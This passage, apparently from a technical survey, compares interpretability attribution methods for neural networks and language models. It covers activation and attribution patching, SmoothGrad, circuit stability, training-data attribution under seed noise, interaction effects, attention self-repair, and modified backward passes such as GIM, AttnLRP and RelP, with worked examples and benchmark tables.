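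These experiments cover heads, neurons and MLP outputs, so they don't establish that a few steps would be enough for a whole residual-stream vector. Patches that large often don't need to be estimated, because there are few enough to run directly. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so patching the residual stream at every layer and position of a 100-token prompt takes 4,800 runs, compared with 120,000 for its heads. Kramár and colleagues recommend ordinary activation patching for whole layers. If a long prompt requires too many runs, they suggest patching blocks of components for a single pair of prompts, and random subsets of components for a larger set of pairs.

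## Noisy gradients and scores that change between runs

Splitting a change into small steps helps only if the gradient at each step is similar to the gradients at nearby points. In a deep network, the gradient can change so quickly that two almost identical inputs get very different scores.

For example, $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ stays within 0.01 of the line $f(x) = x$, so lowering $x$ from 1 to 0 lowers the output by about 1.01. But the derivative is $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, which swings between −9 and 11. It is 6.6 at $x = 1$ and −5.7 at $x = 1.003$. Judging by the gradient, the feature raises the output at the first point and lowers it at the second.

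### Shattered gradients and SmoothGrad

Balduzzi and colleagues described this in 2017 as the shattered gradients problem. A network of ReLU units is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within a region of input space and changes abruptly at the region's border, where a unit switches on or off. Deeper networks have more of these borders. They found that in plain feedforward networks with random weights, the correlation between the gradients at two inputs falls by about half with each layer. After ten layers it is about 0.001, so the gradients at neighbouring inputs are nearly unrelated. Skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged, greatly slow this decline. With batch normalization as well, the correlation falls roughly as one over the square root of the depth, and is still 0.14 after 50 layers.

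These results are for untrained networks, so they explain how the noise can arise but not how much of it a trained classifier has. Transformers also have skip connections, so the same theory predicts less shattering in a language model than in a plain network of equal depth.

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues proposed in the same year, averages the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

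$$\text{SmoothGrad}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla F(x + \epsilon_k).$$

The $\epsilon_k$ are independent samples of Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Smilkov and colleagues suggested a $\sigma$ of 10–20% of the input's range and saw little improvement in the maps beyond about 50 copies.

The average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average, $\mathbb{E}[\nabla F(x+\epsilon)] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}[F(x+\epsilon)]$. SmoothGrad therefore estimates the gradient of a blurred function, whose value at $x$ is the average of $F$ over noisy copies of $x$. In the example above with $\sigma = 0.1$, the ripple averages out and the blurred slope is 1, close to the removal effect. For the saturating function $1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, the same blurring raises the slope only from 0.034 to 0.038, far below the removal effect of 0.993. The noisy copies hardly leave the flat region,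 so saturation needs integrated gradients instead.

People call a saliency map noisy when neighbouring pixels have very different scores. This visual noise is different from statistical error, which a score has if it comes from a sample and another sample would give a different value. A plain gradient involves no sampling, so computing it again gives exactly the same map. SmoothGrad reduces the visual noise but introduces some statistical error. In the example, the standard error with 50 copies is 1.0, as large as the slope itself, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 5,000 copies. A clean-looking map can still be inaccurate, since blurring also removes real detail.

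### The same component on different prompts

Component scores can vary with the prompts, the corrupted version of each prompt, and the method's settings. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured all three kinds of variation in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*.

They first measured exact effects in GPT-2 Small by patching every edge separately for each prompt pair, then compared the results across pairs. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. This method uses no gradients, so the variation reflects real differences in how much an edge matters from prompt to prompt. With edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The gradient estimate thus adds relative variation of its own, but the experiment doesn't establish that shattering is the cause. Errors from saturation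 and cancellation also differ between prompts, so shattered gradients inside language models remain a prediction.

Averaging over many prompts reduces this variation, but a circuit depends on the *order* of the averages, which is more fragile. Suppose two edges have true average scores of 1.00 and 1.05, with standard deviations of about 1 across prompts. Over 100 prompts, each average has a standard error of about 0.1. If the errors are independent, the two edges come out in the wrong order more than a third of the time. When that happens and the cutoff for the circuit falls between them, the circuit includes the edge with the lower true score and leaves out the other.

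Méloux and colleagues tested whole circuits from EAP-IG by changing the data in three ways. They resampled the original prompts with replacement 100 times (a bootstrap), generated new datasets for the same task, and paraphrased the prompts. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of equal size that share half their edges score 0.33. The figures below are averages over pairs of circuits, for the task with the names and for a task where the model must give a later year than the one in the prompt.

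| Model and task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, names | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, names | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, years | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, years | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

They conclude that sampling noise changes individual edges, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording. But a bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing new datasets of the same size, so the first two columns should be similar. The circuits also differ in quality. For Llama-3.2-1B on the names task, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. The conditions probably differ in something besides the resampling, such as dataset size.

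Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index under the bootstrap is above 0.8. Of their eight combinations of model and task, only GPT-2 Small on subject-verb agreement reached that level. It scored 1.00, with a circuit of a single edge.

Variation also depends on the size of the units. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, keeping the top 10% of units by EAP-IG score. It then measured the share of each circuit made up of units that recurred in at least half of the prompts. Across five models and six tasks, the median share was 88.6% for attention heads and whole MLP blocks and 3.9% for single neurons. The high share for heads and blocks is weak evidence of task-specific structure, because the same MLP blocks rank highly on almost every task. Circuits from two different tasks had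 an average Jaccard index of 0.56. The few neurons that recurred within a task were more specific to it. Removing them hurt performance on that task far more than removing another task's neurons did.

### Prompt pairs and settings

Each effect is measured relative to a corrupted prompt, so changing that prompt changes what is being measured. Méloux and colleagues created corrupted prompts for GPT-2 Small by adding Gaussian noise to the word embeddings, with amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The important edges changed with the amplitude, and the overlap between circuits was most erratic at about 0.2. SmoothGrad also adds Gaussian noise, but it does so to smooth the function. Here the noise creates the baseline, so averaging over amplitudes would mix effects measured against different baselines.

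The method's settings can matter even more. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues compared seven versions of edge attribution patching, which differed in where they took gradients, how they combined prompts, and which replacement activations they used. They measured how much each version's circuit overlapped with the most typical of the seven. The lowest overlap was 0.07 on the task with names and 0.09 on the task with years, but 0.53 on subject-verb agreement.

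These circuits were small, and some matched the full model poorly. On the task with the names, five of the versions produced circuits of 3 to 12 edges, and each circuit disagreed with the full model on 69% of inputs. The distance between their output distributions and the model's was also the same to two digits. Which edges these circuits contained apparently made almost no difference, so part of the instability is disagreement between circuits that don't work.

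A larger experiment on GPT-2 Small was less discouraging. When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once on the task with years, only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of 330 circuits. The most frequent edge, from the second-to-last MLP layer to the output, appeared in 91.5% of them. This suggests that the circuits share a stable core of edges, while the other edges vary. Switching to another attribution method can change the circuit more. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports a Jaccard index of only 0.23 between EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task. The index between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks was more than twice as high.

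### Absolute values before averaging

Averaging scores over prompts evens out the variation between them, but a plain average can hide a component whose effect changes sign from prompt to prompt. Suppose a head raises the metric by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest. Its average effect is zero, although it matters on every prompt. Kramár and colleagues therefore take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging, which gives 2 in this example.

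The drawback is that random errors no longer cancel. If a component has no effect and its estimates have Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1, the average absolute value is about 0.8, however many prompts one uses. This component would rank above one that reliably adds 0.5 on every prompt. With signed averages over 100 prompts, the errors would typically shrink to 0.08 and the order would be right. Absolute values also don't show whether a component helps or hurts. Reporting both averages would identify the doubtful cases, which have a large absolute average and a signed average near zero. Activation patching on a few prompts could then distinguish real effects of opposite sign from noise.

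*Beyond Patching* averages earlier in the process, taking gradients with respect to the model's weights and averaging them over five paraphrases of each of 100 prompts. Random differences between paraphrases shrink with the square root of the number averaged, so about 45% of their size remains after averaging five. Ranking attention heads by the size of the averaged gradients did little better than a random order. The ranking became competitive with EAP-IG only after a singular value decomposition, which finds the few directions that account for most of the gradients' variation. The method's main tests measure how strongly the top-ranked heads affect behaviour, so they don't directly show that different paraphrases lead to the same circuit.

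### Another seed, another model

The influence of a training example depends on the network that training would have produced without it, and that network varies between runs. Training twice on the same data with different random seeds gives two different models, because the seed determines the initial weights and the order of the batches. The effect of removing an example is therefore random even if it isn't estimated with gradients. Saliency maps and patches don't have this source of noise, because each concerns one fixed network.

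Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how large this noise is. They trained small convolutional networks on 150 handwritten digits and on 500 photographs, with and without each training example. They repeated each training setup ten times and kept the last five checkpoints of each run, which gave 50 models with the example and 50 without. They then tested whether the example's average effect on each test image differed from zero. The table shows the average p-values. A low value means the effect is hard to explain by noise alone.

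| What varied between runs | Retraining | Influence function | Gradient dot product | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, initial weights | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.363 | 0.003 |
| Digits, batch order | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Photographs, initial weights | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 0.356 |
| Photographs, batch order | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.517 | 0.236 |

Different initial weights cause more noise than a different batch order. Larger models were also noisier. For retraining on the digits with a new batch order, the average p-value rose from 0.025 to 0.370 when the network had a third layer, and to 0.786 for a vision transformer. In a well-calibrated test, examples with no effect would average 0.5, so values such as 0.692 are more useful for comparing conditions than as literal probabilities.

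Gradient cosine has much lower p-values than retraining. Nguyen and colleagues regard this as overconfidence, because an estimate shouldn't be more certain than the effect it estimates. Its stability is less of a problem when the aim is to find similar examples, as in many uses of gradient cosine.

When the initial weights varied in the experiments on digits, no method's average scores correlated with the average effects of retraining. The scores did correlate with the effect of one additional training step on the example, a local change. Nguyen and colleagues also found that some pairs of training and test examples had little noise in most of their experiments, and recommend using and evaluating influence methods only on such pairs. Finding these pairs requires repeated training, which influence methods are meant to avoid.

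Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, dispute the usual reading of these poor correlations. They argue that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy", because deleting one example from a large dataset changes the average outcome too little to detect with a few runs. Detecting a shift in the average at two standard errors takes about $8\sigma^2/\delta^2$ runs with the example and as many without it, where $\delta$ is the shift and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. If $\sigma$ is ten times $\delta$, that is 800 runs of each kind. The 50 seeds in *LoRIF* would be enough to detect shifts of at least 0.4 standard deviations.

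Noise also limits the correlation that any method can reach. If only a tenth of the variance in the measured effects is real, even a perfect method's correlation with them would be at most 0.32. A low correlation can therefore come from poor estimates or noisy measurements, and telling which requires more retraining.

### Influence on a distribution of models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat the randomness in training as part of what influence should describe. Training on a dataset gives a distribution of possible models, and deleting an example changes that distribution. They define influence as a difference between the distributions of some output, such as the test loss, with and without the example. *Mean influence* is the difference between the averages, and *variance influence* is the difference between the variances. *Wasserstein influence* measures how far the outcomes of one distribution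 would have to move to turn it into the other.

Suppose the test loss is 0.5 in every run that trains on a particular example. Without that example, the loss is 0.2 in half the runs and 0.8 in the other half. The example's mean influence is zero, but removing it raises the variance of the loss from 0 to 0.09, and its Wasserstein influence is 0.3.

In their regression with one input, deleting the example with the largest Wasserstein influence changed the average only modestly but made the retrained models' predictions much less certain. On handwritten digits, they selected examples whose deletion should reduce the variance between runs, and retraining without those examples did reduce it.

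To predict the new distribution without retraining on the reduced data, Mlodozeniec and colleagues train several models on the full dataset and shift each model's output by the estimated influence of removing the data. For a network that predicts the strength of concrete, the shifted outputs were closer than the original ones to the outputs of retrained models, both in their averages and in Wasserstein distance. The shift can be computed with influence functions or with unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of an example's weight through every training step. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, unrolled differentiation converges to influence functions as training continues, except in directions where the loss is flat. In their test, the two had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. Koh and Liang's derivation assumed a unique minimum, but this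 result shows that influence functions don't need one. They still describe only small shifts in models that have trained for long enough.

In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) explain why average effects across training runs aren't enough for decisions about data. Suppose deleting one example raises accuracy by 0.1 points in every run, while deleting another raises it by one point in one run out of ten and has no effect in the other nine. Their average effects are equal. Deleting the first is better for someone who plans to retrain once, but deleting the second is better for someone who will train many models and keep the best.

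The f-INE method treats influence as a statistical test. It needs only one training run of the model and one of an auxiliary model, whose signal it subtracts to remove trends common to both. After each pass through the data, it computes the dot product of the test gradient with the gradients of a random batch, once with the training example being scored added to the batch and once without. This gives two sets of values, and the score $\mu$ measures how easy they are to tell apart. If both sets follow bell curves of equal width, $\mu$ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. At $\mu = 2$, a threshold halfway between the centres misclassifies 16% of each set.

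Panda and colleagues tested f-INE on Llama-3.1-8B after adding 50 biased instructions about Joe Biden to its fine-tuning data. The top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of these instructions, compared with 44% for LESS. Across three training runs, the standard deviation of f-INE's scores relative to their mean was 64% lower on average. But on mislabelled digits, f-INE was practically tied with TracIn.

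Three runs are few for measuring variability. Both sets of values also come from a model that has trained on the example, so f-INE doesn't measure what training without that example would have produced. It uses the variation between steps of one run instead of the variation between runs. The results suggest this can give more consistent rankings, but they don't show that $\mu$ predicts the outcome of retraining.

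### What the averages have in common

TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, handles training noise by averaging over $M$ separately trained models. For each model, it approximates the network as linear in its weights, projects the gradients onto $k$ random directions, and computes influence in this smaller space. Averaging reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{M}$, so ten models leave about a third of it. According to Panda and colleagues, the computation grows in proportion to $M(nk^2 + k^3)$ for $n$ training examples, not including the computation needed to train the $M$ models.

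| | SmoothGrad | Many prompts | TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over | noisy copies of one input | prompts for one task | separately trained models |
| Estimates | the gradient of a blurred function | a component's average effect on the task | an example's average influence over training runs |
| Cost | one forward and one backward pass per copy | two forward passes and one backward pass per pair | one training run per model, plus gradients |

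Averaging over many prompts and TRAK both estimate a population average from a sample, and a larger sample brings the estimate closer to that average. SmoothGrad also averages over samples, but it draws them from noise that the user chooses. The choice of $\sigma$ determines which function's gradient is estimated, so adding copies makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove its dependence on $\sigma$.

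Averaging can't remove an error that every member of the sample shares. If attention is saturated on all the prompts, or if every model in an ensemble has learned an example so well that the example's gradient nearly vanishes, the average will be stable but wrong. Even an accurate average can be misleading about a single case. TRAK's average describes how a dataset tends to affect models trained on it, but a developer investigating why one deployed model gave a harmful answer needs to know the influence in the run that produced that model.

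## Interactions and cancelling paths among inputs and components

More samples or smaller steps can improve the estimate of what one part does alone. But when parts work together, even the exact effect of removing each part separately can be misleading.

The logical functions AND and OR show this with two inputs that both equal 1 and have a baseline of 0. AND is the product $x_1x_2$, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. OR is $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, which is 1 if at least one input is 1.

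| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in output without $x_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| Fall in output without $x_2$ | 1 | 0 |
| Fall in output without both | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input, for each | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, for each | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gradient times input gives the exact effect of removing either input alone, because AND and OR are each linear in one input when the other is fixed. Each input therefore gets credit for the whole output of AND and none of the output of OR. The two scores sum to 2 for AND and 0 for OR, but removing both inputs lowers either output by 1. The difference between this joint effect and the sum of the separate effects is the interaction.

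Integrated gradients gets the joint effect right but doesn't show the interaction. It gives each input 0.5 for AND, for OR, and for the average $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, in which the inputs don't interact.

### Scores for pairs of inputs

The mixed second derivative $\partial^2F/\partial x_1\partial x_2$, which measures how the slope for one input changes with the other, tells the three functions apart. It is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for the average. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee built a method for input features on it in 2021, called Integrated Hessians. An integrated-gradients score is itself a function of all the inputs, so one can apply integrated gradients to it a second time and ask how much each input contributed to another input's score. For two different inputs and a baseline of zero, the result is

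$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = x_i x_j\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2F(\alpha\beta x)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

The diagonal entry $\Gamma_{ii}$ holds the rest of input $i$'s score. For AND, all four entries are 1/4. For OR, the diagonal entries are 3/4 and the other two are −1/4. In both cases, each row sums to 1/2, the input's integrated-gradients score, and the whole matrix sums to 1, the change in output. A positive off-diagonal entry means that the two inputs complement each other, and a negative one means that they can substitute for each other.

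Averaging along the path matters when more than two inputs are redundant. If any one of three inputs is enough to produce the full output, as in $1 - (1-x_1)(1-x_2)(1-x_3)$, every mixed second derivative is zero when all three equal 1, because removing two of them still leaves the third. Integrated Hessians also evaluates the derivative where the inputs are only partly present, and gives each pair an interaction of −0.14.

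A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The method therefore needs a smooth replacement for the ReLU units, such as softplus.

The larger obstacle is the amount of computation. Each row of the matrix needs a Hessian-vector product at each point of the double integral. For a text of 1,000 words and a simple grid of 20 by 20 points, that is 400,000 products, while integrated gradients with 20 points needs only 20 backward passes. Among components, the number of pairs is a problem in itself, since the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small form about 528 million pairs. Edin and colleagues consider such methods impractical for language models because they need too much memory and computation. They keep a single backward pass and change its rules.

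### Self-repair in attention

Redundancy is common inside language models. When an experimenter removes one component, others often compensate, so the component looks unimportant. This effect, called self-repair, has the structure of an OR function. Edin and colleagues list three mechanisms from earlier work. Backup attention heads perform a missing head's function, some MLP neurons that normally erase part of a component's contribution erase less of it, and LayerNorm scales up what remains.

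Self-repair differs from saturation because removing the component has little effect, so activation patching also gives it a low score. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their tests wouldn't count such a component as a miss, because the tests treat activation patching as the ground truth. One alternative is the *direct effect*, which is a component's contribution to the final output with all later layers held fixed. It takes little compute to calculate for every component, but it is zero for components that work only through later ones, including everything at token positions before the last.

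Edin and colleagues add a fourth mechanism, the softmax in attention. In their example, a head attends to three positions with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values at these positions are 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. If the first attention score is removed, the softmax moves its weight to the second position, which has the same value, and the output is still 1. Removing only the second score also leaves the output at 1. Removing both moves the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

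The gradient of the output also misses this. Let $a_j$ be the attention scores, $s_j$ the attention weights that the softmax computes from them, and $g_j = \partial z/\partial s_j$ the effect of a weight on the model's output $z$. Raising one score raises its own weight at the rate $s_j(1-s_j)$ and lowers every other weight at the rate $s_ks_j$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j(1-s_j)\,g_j - \sum_{k\ne j}s_ks_j\,g_k = s_j\sum_{k\neq j}s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

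The last step holds because the weights sum to one, so $1 - s_j$ is the sum of the other weights. In the example, $g$ is 1 for the first two positions and 0 for the third. The gradient for the first score is therefore $0.5\times[0.5\times(1-1) + 0\times(1-0)] = 0$, although the gradient for its weight is 1. Raising the first score adds more of the first value but removes an equal amount of the second, and the two effects cancel.

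Saturated attention also makes the gradient vanish, because the product $s_js_k$ is tiny for every pair of positions when one weight is close to 1. Here the weights are 0.5, so the product is as large as it can be, and the gradient vanishes because $g_j - g_k$ is zero. The softmax fix in AtP\* computes the new weights exactly, but it doesn't help. Removing the first score changes the weights by −0.5, 0.5 and 0, and multiplying these changes by $g$ and summing gives zero, which is the correct effect of that single removal.

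Real values are rarely identical. Edin and colleagues prove a bound that applies when all positions with a weight above some threshold $\epsilon$ have equal $g$. The gradient for one of these positions is at most $\epsilon s_j$ times the sum of $|g_j - g_k|$ over the positions below the threshold. If $\epsilon = 0.01$, the weight $s_j$ is 0.5, and ten positions below the threshold each have $|g_j - g_k| = 1$, the gradient can't exceed 0.05.

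To look for the effect in trained models, they took the attention patterns that contained a weight in the top 1% by importance and at least two weights above 0.01. They counted a pattern as self-repair if the values of $g$ at those positions varied by less than 10% relative to their mean. They found cases in every input, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. Removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each separately. The count depends on the chosen thresholds, and they selected patterns for which the formula already predicts compensation. The experiment therefore shows that attention self-repair occurs, but not how much of the error in attribution scores it causes.

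### Three changes to the backward pass

Edin and colleagues' method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes three operations in the backward pass and leaves the forward pass unchanged. The changes are designed so that each part's score reflects what would happen if the parts it interacts with changed too. GIM needs the same compute and memory as ordinary attribution patching, plus a small amount to store LayerNorm's scaling factors and recompute the softmax.

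GIM's first change is to divide the attention scores by a temperature of 2 and recompute the weights before computing the softmax derivatives. This makes the weights more even, so positions that had almost no weight now contribute to the formula above. Their values are likely to differ from those of the main positions, so the differences $g_j - g_k$ no longer all vanish.

Suppose the scores in the example are 5, 5 and 0. The weights are then 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003. At a temperature of 2, they become 0.480, 0.480 and 0.039. The table compares the estimates with the true change in the head's output when a patch lowers one or both of the high scores from 5 to −5.

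| | One score lowered | Both lowered |
|---|---|---|
| True change | −0.003 | −0.983 |
| Ordinary gradient | −0.017 | −0.033 |
| Gradient at temperature 2 | −0.189 | −0.379 |

The higher temperature brings the estimate for the joint change much closer to the true value, but the estimate is still less than half that value. For a single change, it makes the estimate more than ten times worse. Edin and colleagues found this technique by trial and error, choosing what best matched the effects of joint removals. They set the temperature using two datasets and one model, Gemma-2 2B, and later found that the best value varies between models and datasets.

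The second change holds LayerNorm's scaling factor constant. Nanda had suggested this for large patches, but here it is meant to undo self-repair. If two components write the same vector $v$ into an otherwise empty residual stream, scaling $2v$ to length 1 gives the same result as scaling $v$ to length 1. Removing one component therefore doesn't change the normalized output, and the gradient along $v$ is zero. With the scale fixed at the length of $2v$, each component gets half the credit.

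Freezing the scale can make some estimates less accurate. Kramár and colleagues analysed a toy model of the normalization step alone. Freezing reduced the error when the original and patched vectors had the same length, and almost always when the angle between them was more than 60 degrees, but it often increased the error for small patches. A single head usually makes a small change to the residual stream, so freezing may well worsen the estimate of the effect of removing that head alone.

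The third change concerns products, which raise the same problem as the AND function. Attention scores are products of queries and keys, and both depend on the same residual stream $X$. In Edin and colleagues' example, $X = 3$, the query is $4X = 12$ and the key is $5X = 15$, so the attention score is 180. Setting $X$ to zero lowers the score by 180. The derivative is $4\times15 + 12\times5 = 120$, and multiplying it by the change of 3 gives 360, twice the true effect. Each term contributes the full 180, the first for the effect of $X$ through the query and the second for its effect through the key.

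GIM therefore halves the gradient at three kinds of product: queries with keys, attention weights with values, and the two branches that many MLP layers multiply together. This changes the ranking of the scores as well as their size. A path through a query passes through two of these products, so its score falls to a quarter, while a path that stays in the residual stream keeps its full score.

The correction assumes that a component affects both factors equally. If a component's output reaches only the query in the example, removing it still lowers the score by 180. The ordinary gradient correctly gives $3\times4\times15=180$, but the correction halves this to 90. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by 2 is too coarse for single components, which often contribute more to one factor than to the other.

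### How well the changes work

On the circuit track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, GIM has an average CPR of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG with interpolated inputs, and it scores higher in all 11 combinations of task and model. EAP-IG had gained most on the task with the names, where GIM scores 2.59 and EAP-IG 2.19. GIM's lead is larger on the other tasks, where it averages 1.88 and EAP-IG averages 1.20.

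Like EAP-IG, GIM outscored edge activation patching on both Qwen-2.5 tasks, and its margins were wider than EAP-IG's. GIM scored 2.02 against 1.21 on the names task and 2.47 against 0.85 on multiple-choice questions. On GPT-2 it scored slightly lower than edge activation patching, at 2.24 against 2.30. The Qwen results support the idea that interactions matter when one cuts many edges at once, as the benchmark does.

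The advantage disappears on the benchmark's other measure, the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), where 0 is best. GIM and EAP-IG with interpolated inputs both average 0.07, and plain edge attribution patching averages 0.08. On multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, GIM scores 0.21 and the plain method scores 0.09.

CMD ranks edges by the absolute values of their scores, so Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's strength may be in telling helpful edges from harmful ones. They also object that CMD can penalise a method for correctly finding a strong edge that works against the right answer, because including that edge can make the circuit perform worse than the model and raise its distance. But CPR has the opposite bias, because it gives higher scores to circuits that outperform the model. GIM's score of 3.54 for Gemma-2 on the names task means that its circuits favoured the right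 answer about three and a half times as strongly as the full model did, on average over circuit sizes. This is good evidence that GIM finds what pushes the model towards the answer, but weaker evidence that the circuits explain the model's actual behaviour, which also depends on the opposing edges.

Edin and colleagues also used the modified backward pass, GIM, on inputs in the experiment with six text datasets and seven models. For the five Llama and Qwen models, they could compare it with AttnLRP, an earlier method that also changes the backward pass. Averaged over these 30 combinations of model and dataset, GIM and AttnLRP both score 0.69 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.44 for gradient times input and 0.40 for integrated gradients. Sufficiency measures how far the prediction falls when the *lowest*-scoring words are removed first, so lower is better. On this measure, GIM averages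 0.36, AttnLRP 0.39, integrated gradients 0.58 and gradient times input 0.64. On Gemma-2 2B, however, integrated gradients beat GIM on comprehensiveness for three of the six datasets.

To find out which changes mattered, Edin and colleagues tested each one alone and then removed each one from the full method. They did this only for inputs, with five of the models. The table gives the average comprehensiveness over the 30 combinations, which is 0.38 without any of the changes and 0.67 with all three.

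| Change | Only this one | All except this one |
|---|---|---|
| Higher softmax temperature | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Frozen LayerNorm scale | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Halved products | 0.49 | 0.36 |

Freezing LayerNorm and halving the products together account for almost all of the improvement, though neither achieves much of it alone. The temperature, the only one of the three changes that Edin and colleagues devised, makes little difference to the average. It helps slightly more on sufficiency, improving it from 0.32 to 0.29. They conclude that each change contributes, because removing any of them lowers the scores in most combinations, but the contributions are very unequal.

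They expect the results to carry over to circuits, since both uses rely on the same gradients. But without a test on circuits, it is unclear how much of the CPR of 2.13 comes from correcting attention self-repair. The correction could matter more for circuits, because they include edges into queries and keys, which are the edges that self-repair hides.

### When a joint effect is the wrong answer

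Edin and colleagues explain the case for joint effects with a firing squad example from the philosophy of causation. If two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot alone would have killed him, preventing one shot doesn't save him, so testing the soldiers one at a time would suggest that neither caused his death.

But someone who plans to change only one thing needs to know the effect of changing it alone. An engineer who wants to delete a single attention head to save computation benefits if another head takes over. For this engineer, the relevant figure is the single effect of −0.003 in the table above, and an estimate of −0.189 is a serious error.

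Edin and colleagues raise this doubt themselves and say that the choice depends on the causal question. If a change to a component would alter several interacting attention scores at once, the joint effect is the right one to estimate. For components in early layers, it is hard to tell which later scores would change, because the number of paths to them grows exponentially with depth. GIM treats all of the interacting scores as changing, an assumption they call naive. They suggest that future methods should estimate whether a given change would affect several scores and use that estimate to choose between the two effects.

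### Backward rules from pixels to components

The two changes that account for most of the benefit come from work on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an input attribution method. Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 to score the pixels that an image classifier relied on. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the central principle of LRP's backward pass as conservation: the contributions in every layer add up to the output score. Integrated gradients has a similar property, completeness, but it holds only at the input.

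Ordinary gradients break conservation at products. For $z = xy$, gradient times input gives $xy$ to each factor, so the contributions add up to $2z$. Halving each contribution restores the total to $z$. Requiring conservation therefore leads to the same correction as Edin and colleagues' example with 180 and 360.

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) was an early application of LRP to components. It adapted LRP to translation models to find out which attention heads mattered, stopping the calculation at the layer that contained the heads instead of continuing to the input words.

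In 2022, Ali and colleagues proposed holding attention weights and LayerNorm's scaling factors constant when attributing a transformer's output to its inputs. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, early implementations of this approach had no rules for the MLP blocks. Achtibat and colleagues extended LRP in 2024 with AttnLRP, which also splits the credit at products equally between the factors. They justified this with Shapley values, which come from game theory and average a player's contribution over all orders in which the players could join. If two factors start at zero, their product becomes nonzero only when the second one joins, so each factor gets half the credit on average.

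*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses AttnLRP to find out which past values a forecasting model relies on. The paper writes AttnLRP as the input times a gradient with small changes to the local rules, computed in one backward pass, so it needs no separate algorithm. The modified gradient can therefore replace the ordinary gradient in any formula that contains one.

RelP (Rezaei Jafari et al.) makes this replacement in attribution patching. Its rules overlap with GIM's, but the two methods treat attention differently.

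| Operation | RelP | GIM |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm scale | constant | constant |
| Attention weights | constant | gradient at temperature 2 |
| Product of queries and keys | no gradient passes | halved |
| Product of attention weights and values | full gradient to the values | halved |
| Product inside the MLP | halved | halved |
| MLP activation function | output divided by input | ordinary gradient |

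The last rule deals with saturation and other curvature in the MLP. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, multiplies its input $x$ by a factor $\Phi(x)$ between 0 and 1, and RelP treats this factor as constant. The coefficient is then the output divided by the input, which is the average slope between zero and $x$. When the input changes from 2 to 0, the output falls by 1.95. The rule gives exactly this change, while the slope at 2 gives a fall of 2.17. The rule doesn't always help when the baseline comes from the other prompt. When the input changes from 2 to 1, the output falls by 1.11, and the ordinary gradient's estimate of 1.09 is closer than the rule's 0.98.

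RelP improved the correlation with activation patching less for the outputs of attention layers than for MLP outputs. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues think that studying gradients in attention more closely could lead to better rules. The gains for attention may be smaller because holding attention weights constant gives queries and keys a score of zero, so a component that works only by changing where a later head attends gets no credit. Edin and colleagues make the same objection to Ali and colleagues' method.

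A correlation also doesn't test the size of the estimates, since scores that are all half as large as they should be would still correlate perfectly. This correlation also compares RelP with single removals, whereas GIM uses some of the same rules to approximate joint removals. When components interact strongly, one set of scores can't be accurate for both single and joint removals. The rules may help in both settings because they also make gradients less noisy, which is the reason Rezaei Jafari and colleagues give for using them.

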